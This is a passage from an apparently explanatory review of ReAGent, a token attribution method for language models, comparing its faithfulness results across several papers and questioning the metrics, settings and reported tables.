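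The abstract of the ReAGent paper describes the method as "consistently" more faithful than its rivals. The full results, with six models, three datasets and two measures, are less uniform. ReAGent comes first in 23 of the 36 comparisons, with 14 of its first places on Soft-NC and 9 on Soft-NS:

| Dataset | First places on GPT models | First places on OPT models |
|---|---|---|
| LongRA | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
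| TellMeWhy | 3 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| WikiBio | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Total | 8 of 18 | 15 of 18 |

Zhao and Shan acknowledge that no method is consistently best and that ReAGent leads in "more than half" of the cases. All 36 of ReAGent's results are significantly above the baseline of random scores, with *p*-values of 0.05 or less. Integrated Gradients, the next best method on average, was at or below the baseline in ten cases. However, Zhao and Shan report no significance tests between ReAGent and the other methods, and some results were very close. On TellMeWhy with the smaller GPT-2, for example, ReAGent scored 1.404 on Soft-NS and Gradient SHAP scored 1.405.

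On WikiBio, the results differ between model families because the other methods did worse on OPT. ReAGent's average Soft-NC was nearly the same for both families, at 1.98 on the GPT models and 1.99 on the OPT models. Integrated Gradients and LIME shared the six first places on the GPT models, but none of their 12 results on the OPT models differed significantly from the random baseline. Zhao and Shan suggest that the two families may work differently internally. They do not investigate why methods that did well on one family failed on the other, and an error in applying the methods to OPT would produce the same pattern.

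ReAGent's two scores for OPT-6.7B on TellMeWhy are uncertain, because its averages on that dataset are higher than the individual results allow. The averages would be consistent with scores of 8.42 on Soft-NC and 1.62 on Soft-NS, but the full results list 2.36 and 0.57. If the averages are correct, ReAGent has 24 first places.

### The distractor test

LongRA also allows a test besides Soft-NS and Soft-NC. Removing the distractor sentence does not change the prediction, so a good explanation should include the clue, such as "Japan", and leave out the distractor. In Zhao and Shan's example, the prompt mentions arriving in Tennessee, then a phone call with a husband, then a favorite city, and GPT-2 continues with "Nashville". ReAGent gave high scores to "Tennessee" and "city", while Integrated Gradients identified "Tennessee" but also gave weight to the phone call.

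For the full test on the smaller GPT-2, Zhao and Shan first ran the greedy search by Vafa and colleagues on each prompt. They then took the same number of top-scoring tokens from every other method and counted how often these tokens included the clue and how often they avoided the distractor entirely:

| Method | Includes the clue | Avoids the distractor |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | 1 | 0.667 |
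| Gradient SHAP | 1 | 0.592 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.987 | 0.503 |
| Attention, all layers | 0.936 | 0.707 |
| ReAGent | 0.930 | 0.710 |
| Attention, last layer | 0.898 | 0.745 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.471 | 0.471 |
| Attention rollout | 0.357 | 0.930 |

No method beats ReAGent in both columns, but plain averaged attention practically ties with it. The two differ by about one prompt or less, out of at most 149 per model. Their Soft-NC scores on the same model and dataset were much further apart, at 4.01 for ReAGent and −0.23 for attention. This may be because the distractor test depends only on which tokens rank highest, while Soft-NC also depends on how concentrated the scores are.

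Vafa and colleagues had reported a much worse result for averaged attention, which avoided the distractor in only 2% of cases. They added tokens in order of attention until the model could make its original prediction from them. This took 14.5 tokens on average, compared with 7.1 for greedy search, and a longer list is more likely to include a distractor token. Using the same length for all methods removes that disadvantage, although Zhao and Shan acknowledge that a length chosen by greedy search favors greedy search.

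A weakness of the test is that an unchanged prediction does not prove the model ignored the distractor. The distractor may have changed the probability of "Tokyo" while leaving it the most likely prediction, in which case an explanation that includes a distractor word could be correct.

### Do natural substitutes help?

Zhao and Shan also ran ReAGent with two other sources of substitutes: random tokens from the vocabulary and random tokens of the same part of speech, so that a noun replaces a noun. If natural-looking text makes the scores more faithful, RoBERTa's substitutes should do best.

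| Model | RoBERTa: rounds | RoBERTa: Soft-NS | RoBERTa: Soft-NC | Random: rounds | Random: Soft-NS | Random: Soft-NC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 354M | 244 | 2.36 | 2.27 | 4,041 | 1.95 | 5.58 |
| GPT-2 1.5B | 239 | 1.22 | 5.11 | 4,379 | 1.34 | 8.17 |
| GPT-J 6B | 364 | 1.59 | 2.74 | 3,126 | 0.94 | 6.91 |
| OPT 350M | 108 | 1.48 | 3.14 | 3,776 | 1.53 | 3.95 |
| OPT 1.3B | 265 | 0.81 | 4.66 | 4,291 | 1.14 | 7.51 |
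| OPT 6.7B | 259 | 0.88 | 7.49 | 4,878 | 0.88 | 9.43 |

Random tokens gave a higher Soft-NC than RoBERTa's replacements on all six models. They also gave a higher Soft-NS on four, but the Soft-NS differences were small, and RoBERTa's average Soft-NS was slightly higher. Zhao and Shan conclude that the alternatives do not consistently improve faithfulness. The Soft-NS results for random tokens support that conclusion, but the Soft-NC results do not.

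Random substitutes needed 9 to 35 times as many rounds as RoBERTa's. The extra rounds may themselves have raised Soft-NC, because ReAGent's scores become more concentrated as rounds accumulate. But substitutes of the same part of speech also took 1,554 to 2,810 rounds, and their Soft-NC was lower than RoBERTa's on five of the six models, so extra rounds alone are not enough to raise it.

Pham and colleagues found that attribution methods do best under measures that damage text the way the methods do, which suggests another possible explanation. Soft-NC zeroes parts of embeddings, and random words may resemble that damage more closely than RoBERTa's fluent substitutes do. Running all three versions for the same number of rounds would help separate these explanations.

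RoBERTa's clear advantage is speed, but this may partly reflect an easier stopping test. Its substitutes fit the context and sometimes restore the original word, so the target is more likely to stay among the top three predictions even if the scores are poor. With random tokens, runs on OPT-6.7B averaged 4,878 rounds, so most must have reached the limit of 5,000. Zhao and Shan's stated procedure leaves such runs out of the average, and they do not say how they handled prompts where all three runs reached the limit.

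### Sensitivity to settings

Zhao and Shan write that ReAGent's faithfulness is not sensitive to its settings within the ranges they recommend. They tested this on LongRA with the smaller GPT-2, varying the share of tokens replaced in each round, the maximum number of rounds and the number of repeated runs:

| Share replaced | Maximum rounds | Runs | Soft-NS | Soft-NC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5,000 | 5 | 1.91 | 1.62 |
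| 10% | 5,000 | 3 | 2.09 | 3.01 |
| 10% | 3,000 | 5 | 1.75 | 2.17 |
| 30% | 3,000 | 3 | 1.75 | 2.17 |
| 30% | 3,000 | 5 | 2.09 | 4.01 |
| 30% | 3,000 | 3 | 2.41 | 1.48 |
| 30% | 5,000 | 3 | 2.04 | 1.64 |

Every result is above the random baseline, as Zhao and Shan conclude from the table. But Soft-NC ranges from 1.48 to 4.01, or from about 4 to 55 times the baseline, and no setting has a clear effect. At 10% and 5,000 rounds, going from three runs to five lowered Soft-NC from 3.01 to 1.62, although more runs should reduce the noise. The table also has two entries for 30%, 3,000 rounds and three runs, with different results. The first has the same scores as the row above it, which suggests a copying error in either the settings or the scores.

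Zhao and Shan say they used that combination for their main results. But the LongRA scores they report there for this model, 2.09 and 4.01, match the row with five runs, which has the highest Soft-NC of the seven. With a Soft-NC of 1.48, ReAGent would have finished fourth, behind Gradient SHAP (1.87), Integrated Gradients (1.83) and Input×Gradient (1.79).

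## Retests on newer models and a dispute over the metric

Zhao and Shan's rankings depend on Soft-NS and Soft-NC. In *Grad-ELLM*, Huang and Chan (2026) argue that these metrics can favor a method for a reason unrelated to faithfulness. They published the paper in January 2026 and later revised and retitled it. It also introduces Grad-ELLM, an attribution method that combines attention with gradients, which they tested with their own metric.

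### Keeping more text

A method can do better on both Soft-NS and Soft-NC if its importance scores are higher on average. Soft-NS uses a token's score as its chance of being kept, so a method whose scores average 0.4 keeps about 40% of the text, and one whose scores average 0.1 keeps about 10%. The model is more likely to repeat its original prediction with 40% of the text, even if the other method ranks the tokens better. Soft-NC uses the same scores as chances of removal, so a higher average removes more text and tends to change the prediction more.

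Huang and Chan illustrate this with film reviews from the IMDb dataset, using Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model newer than those in the 2024 tests. The comparison does not include ReAGent.

| Method | Average words kept | Soft-NS | Soft-NC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value Zeroing (blanks one token at a time) | 8 | 0.032 | 0.004 |
| Attention, last layer | 17 | 0.052 | 0.004 |
| Integrated Gradients | 18 | 0.089 | 0.005 |
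| Input×Gradient | 19 | 0.086 | 0.006 |
| Saliency (gradients alone) | 21 | 0.087 | 0.006 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 | 0.013 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 | 0.005 |

The Soft-NS results support the objection. Random scores carry no information about the model, but they beat every established method because they keep about four times as many words as the gradient methods. The Soft-NC results are less clear, since random scores also remove four times as many words but have no more effect on the prediction.

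The remedy is to raise every score to a power α, chosen separately for each text and method so that the average score equals a target π:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

Here *m* is the number of tokens. Suppose one method gives four tokens the scores 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2, and another gives them 0.64, 0.16, 0.04 and 0.04. Both rank the tokens identically, but the first keeps 1.6 tokens on average and the second keeps 0.88. The second set of scores is the first set squared, so the two methods get the same result after the adjustment. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve.

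The adjustment also matters for ReAGent because its final scores come from a softmax. Raising these scores to the power α has the same effect on their ratios as multiplying all the running scores by α. With α = 0.1, a ratio of 400 to 1 between two tokens becomes 1.8 to 1. Scores that have become very concentrated over many rounds therefore lose most of that concentration when the test requires a larger share of the text.

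Huang and Chan also keep or blank whole tokens, instead of zeroing individual numbers inside each embedding.

### ReAGent's results on Llama and Mistral

Huang and Chan tested ReAGent on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, using five datasets. Two of these, TellMeWhy and WikiBio, also appear in the 2024 tests. In the other three, the model must give one of two answers. It judges whether a film review is positive or negative in IMDb and SST2, and answers yes-or-no questions about a passage in BoolQ.

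They ran the adjusted measures in two ways. In the ordinary version, blanking a token can also change how the model spreads its attention over the remaining tokens. In the fixed-attention version, the model reuses the attention weights from the original text, so the result depends mainly on the information in the blanked tokens.

Two further tests, deletion and insertion, cover only the three datasets with two possible answers. They remove or add tokens in order of importance, 5% at a time, and measure how often the model's answer differs from the original. If the ranking is good, the answer changes after few tokens are deleted and returns to the original after few are added.

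| Test | Better | Llama, ReAGent | Llama, random | Mistral, ReAGent | Mistral, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | higher | 0.459 | 0.427 | 0.419 | 0.365 |
| Comprehensiveness | higher | 0.761 | 0.779 | 0.502 | 0.499 |
| Sufficiency, fixed attention | higher | 0.506 | 0.482 | 0.487 | 0.476 |
| Comprehensiveness, fixed attention | higher | 0.443 | 0.466 | 0.622 | 0.602 |
| Deletion | higher | 0.237 | 0.231 | 0.233 | 0.238 |
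| Insertion | lower | 0.212 | 0.213 | 0.218 | 0.224 |

ReAGent is modestly better than random on sufficiency and about equal to it on everything else. This is very different from the 2024 results, where its largest lead was on Soft-NC. Its small advantage on Mistral in the fixed-attention comprehensiveness test depends on SST2, where it scored 1.262 against 1.031 for random. Without that dataset, its average would be 0.462, below random's 0.495.

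The deletion and insertion results are the most damaging to ReAGent because they depend only on how each method ranks the tokens, not on the average score or its concentration. On Llama, Input×Gradient scored 0.265 for deletion and 0.144 for insertion, clearly better than random on both. Value Zeroing had the best deletion score among the established methods, at 0.286. These tests leave the model with unnatural text, which ReAGent's substitutes are meant to avoid, so they may favor methods that also blank tokens. But that would not explain why gradient methods, which blank nothing, also did better than ReAGent.

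Comprehensiveness, one of the adjusted measures, does not always separate attribution methods from random scores. On the much larger Llama-3.1-70B, where Huang and Chan did not test ReAGent, random scores averaged 0.377 on comprehensiveness, compared with 0.366 for Integrated Gradients, 0.372 for Input×Gradient and 0.370 for DeepLIFT, another gradient-based method. Either these methods are no better than chance at finding words whose removal matters, or the measure does not detect the difference. A comprehensiveness score close to random is therefore weaker evidence against ReAGent than its deletion and insertion results.

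### A limit of 32 rounds

The best argument in ReAGent's favor is that Huang and Chan allowed it very few rounds. They capped runs at 32 rounds using Inseq's *max_probe_steps* setting, which defaults to 3,000. In the 2024 tests, the average run took between 108 and 364 rounds, on prompts of only 35 to 50 tokens.

The IMDb reviews are longer, averaging about 160 words if the random scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the 80 kept words are therefore half the review. One run of 32 rounds provides 32 measurements, too few to separate the effects of 160 words unless only a handful matter. Inseq runs 16 probes in parallel by default, so Huang and Chan would have had up to 512 measurements if they kept that setting. Each measurement would still combine the effects of about 48 replaced words.

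Having too few rounds should do less harm on short prompts, and there is some sign of this. On TellMeWhy and WikiBio with fixed attention, ReAGent beat random on sufficiency in all four comparisons, by 0.023 to 0.044. On the other three datasets, it did so in only three of six. But in those four comparisons, every other method beat random by more than twice ReAGent's margin, and ReAGent scored below random on comprehensiveness in three of them. The low limit on rounds may explain part of ReAGent's poor performance, but measuring how much would require a rerun with more rounds.

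More rounds might not help on the sentiment datasets. The prompt tells the model to answer "Positive" or "Negative", so if the replacements leave that instruction intact, the original answer will probably remain among the three most likely tokens. ReAGent's stopping test would then pass even with random scores.

A longer run would also be expensive. These are the average times per IMDb review, in seconds, on one consumer graphics card:

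| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Integrated Gradients | 6.45 | 9.05 |
| ReAGent | 17.50 | 18.70 |
| Value Zeroing | 45.20 | 47.80 |

Even when limited to 32 rounds, ReAGent took 28 times as long as Input×Gradient on Llama and nearly three times as long as Integrated Gradients. This is further evidence against Zhao and Shan's claim that avoiding gradients minimizes computation. If time grows in proportion to the number of rounds, a run using all 3,000 could take up to 27 minutes for one review.

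### Does the objection apply to the 2024 results?

The objection fails if Zhao and Shan scaled every method's scores to add up to 1. The average score would then be 1/*m* for every method, so each would keep the same expected amount of text. ReAGent's scores do add up to 1, but Zhao and Shan do not say in the paper how they scaled the other methods' scores, so the objection may still hold.

Zhao and Shan probably scaled down the random baseline's scores too, and they may have treated the other methods in the same way. In their results on LongRA with the larger GPT-2, ReAGent's Soft-NC is about 1,900 times the random baseline's (a logarithm of 7.56). Unless ReAGent's own Soft-NC was far above 1, the baseline's must have been about 0.0005 or less. Random scores averaging 0.5 would have zeroed half of each token's embedding, which is unlikely to change the prediction so little.

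If they did not, the bias could have worked against ReAGent. Its average score in a 36-token context is 0.028. A rival method with a higher average would have kept more text in one test and removed more in the other, and both would tend to raise its results. But unscaled gradients can also be very small or negative, so the direction of any bias is uncertain.

Concentrated scores may have an advantage over evenly spread ones, and making their averages equal would not remove it. Nobody has published a retest of the GPT-2, GPT-J and OPT models with Huang and Chan's adjustment, which would show how much of ReAGent's original lead depends on how its scores are distributed.

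### A second place that the table does not support

Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026) reach a more favorable verdict in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*. Their method, HETA, multiplies two quantities. The first estimates how much information flows from a token to the prediction through the model's attention layers. The second combines the effect of masking the token with the curvature of the target's log-probability, or how quickly its gradient changes. Curvature can reveal a token's influence even where the gradient is close to zero.

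Pramanik and colleagues compared HETA with nine other methods on three models and three datasets (LongRA, TellMeWhy and WikiBio), using two measures, Soft-NC and Soft-NS. They write that HETA came first and ReAGent "consistently ranks second". Their table has 18 columns, one for each combination of model, dataset and measure, and ReAGent is second in only five. On GPT-J and LongRA, for example, its Soft-NC is 1.68, behind Integrated Gradients at 1.87 and a method called Peering at 2.05.

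There is a more serious problem with the table. Four of its rows for GPT-J match rows in the 2024 ReAGent paper to two decimal places, but the 2024 rows belong to different methods and are averages over six models:

| Method in the HETA paper | Method in the 2024 paper | LongRA, Soft-NC / Soft-NS | TellMeWhy, Soft-NC / Soft-NS | WikiBio, Soft-NC / Soft-NS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | Input×Gradient | 1.42 / 0.03 | 1.46 / −0.22 | 0.49 / −0.08 |
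| TDD-backward | Gradient SHAP | 1.10 / −0.12 | 1.89 / −0.03 | 0.11 / 0.51 |
| Attention rollout | LIME | 0.41 / −0.01 | 0.25 / −0.09 | 1.91 / 0.46 |
| fAML | Attention rollout | 0.21 / −0.10 | 0.05 / −0.09 | 0.21 / −0.02 |

The row for Integrated Gradients also matches the 2024 average for the same method, a Soft-NC of 1.87. That average is not a result for GPT-J, on which Zhao and Shan had measured 4.89 on LongRA. Similarly, five LongRA rows for Llama-3.1-70B match the 2024 averages for the largest OPT model. Separate experiments would be unlikely to produce so many identical figures, so these rows cannot be treated as measurements of the listed methods and models.

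For GPT-J on LongRA, Zhao and Shan reported in 2024 that ReAGent had a Soft-NC of 5.48 and a Soft-NS of 1.76, while the HETA table lists 1.68 and 0.37. Both papers use the same model, dataset and measures, so if both sets of results are correct, the papers' settings or scaling must differ greatly.

Pramanik and colleagues also built a test from 2,000 paragraphs that join an irrelevant story to a science passage containing the answer to a question. A method's result is the total importance of selected tokens in the science passage minus the total in the story. The scores in a paragraph add up to 1, so the result cannot exceed 1 for a method that gives no negative scores. ReAGent and HETA give none, but their reported results for GPT-J are 3.60 and 4.80. The calculation must have differed from the definition, so ReAGent's second place on this test is no more reliable than its place in the main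 table.

### The missing occlusion baseline

In *Noiser*, Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues (2025) adopted Zhao and Shan's evaluation and used their code for two attention methods, but did not test ReAGent. Their work is still relevant because they included plain occlusion, which the 2024 comparison left out.

Noiser adds random noise to one token's embedding at a time and measures how far the target's probability falls. For each token, it first finds the largest amount of noise that leaves the top prediction unchanged. It then uses the smallest of these amounts for every token, so that no token receives more noise than its own limit.

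The tests covered six Qwen, Gemma and Llama models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. Ghasemi Madani and colleagues combined Soft-NS and Soft-NC into one score by adding their logarithms, each relative to random. On WikiBio, Noiser averaged 5.58 and occlusion 3.67, followed by a variant of Integrated Gradients at 2.55. LIME averaged 1.54. Occlusion was also second on LongRA, at 3.01 against Noiser's 5.07. The LongRA table probably contains an error, though, since eight of the ten methods have identical scores for two Gemma models. On a third dataset, of short factual statements, occlusion scored lower than several gradient methods.

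These scores are not directly comparable with ReAGent's because the models differ, but they show that occlusion could outperform most of the methods in the 2024 comparison under nearly the same test. Occlusion is also much simpler than ReAGent and needs much less computation. It is still unknown whether ReAGent's substitutes and repeated rounds improve on occlusion.

### Other black-box approaches

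Other researchers reduce the number of model runs by scoring units larger than tokens. MExGen, a method from 2025, first scores spans such as sentences and then divides the important ones into smaller parts. For a prompt with 25 sentences of 20 tokens each, removing every token in turn takes 500 model runs, but removing each sentence and then each token in the three highest-scoring sentences takes 85. This approach can miss a decisive word in a sentence that scores low as a whole, because it never scores that sentence's words individually.

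Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, train a separate scoring model to distinguish the target model's real prompt-response pairs from mismatched ones. A second network then learns to select the prompt sentences that best account for a chosen sentence of the response. Both use only text, so the method suits commercial interfaces that do not return the probabilities ReAGent needs.

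Training takes 20,000 queries to the target model, and explaining a prompt afterwards takes none. The sentence-level version of LIME in the same paper uses 1,000 queries per prompt, so it uses more queries in total when there are more than 20 prompts to explain.

Rezaee and colleagues tested their method on biographies that Llama-3.1-8B wrote from lists of facts, but did not compare it with ReAGent. They had Llama write again from only the selected facts, then from only the remaining ones, and used another model to judge how well each new text supported the original sentence. The difference between the two support scores was 0.108 for their method, compared with 0.131 for LIME and −0.244 for random selection. When they measured the probability of the original sentence, their method scored 0.124, while matching words between the facts and the sentence scored 0.725. Their trained model learns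 which sentences tend to go together across many responses, so they describe its scores as observational, not causal.
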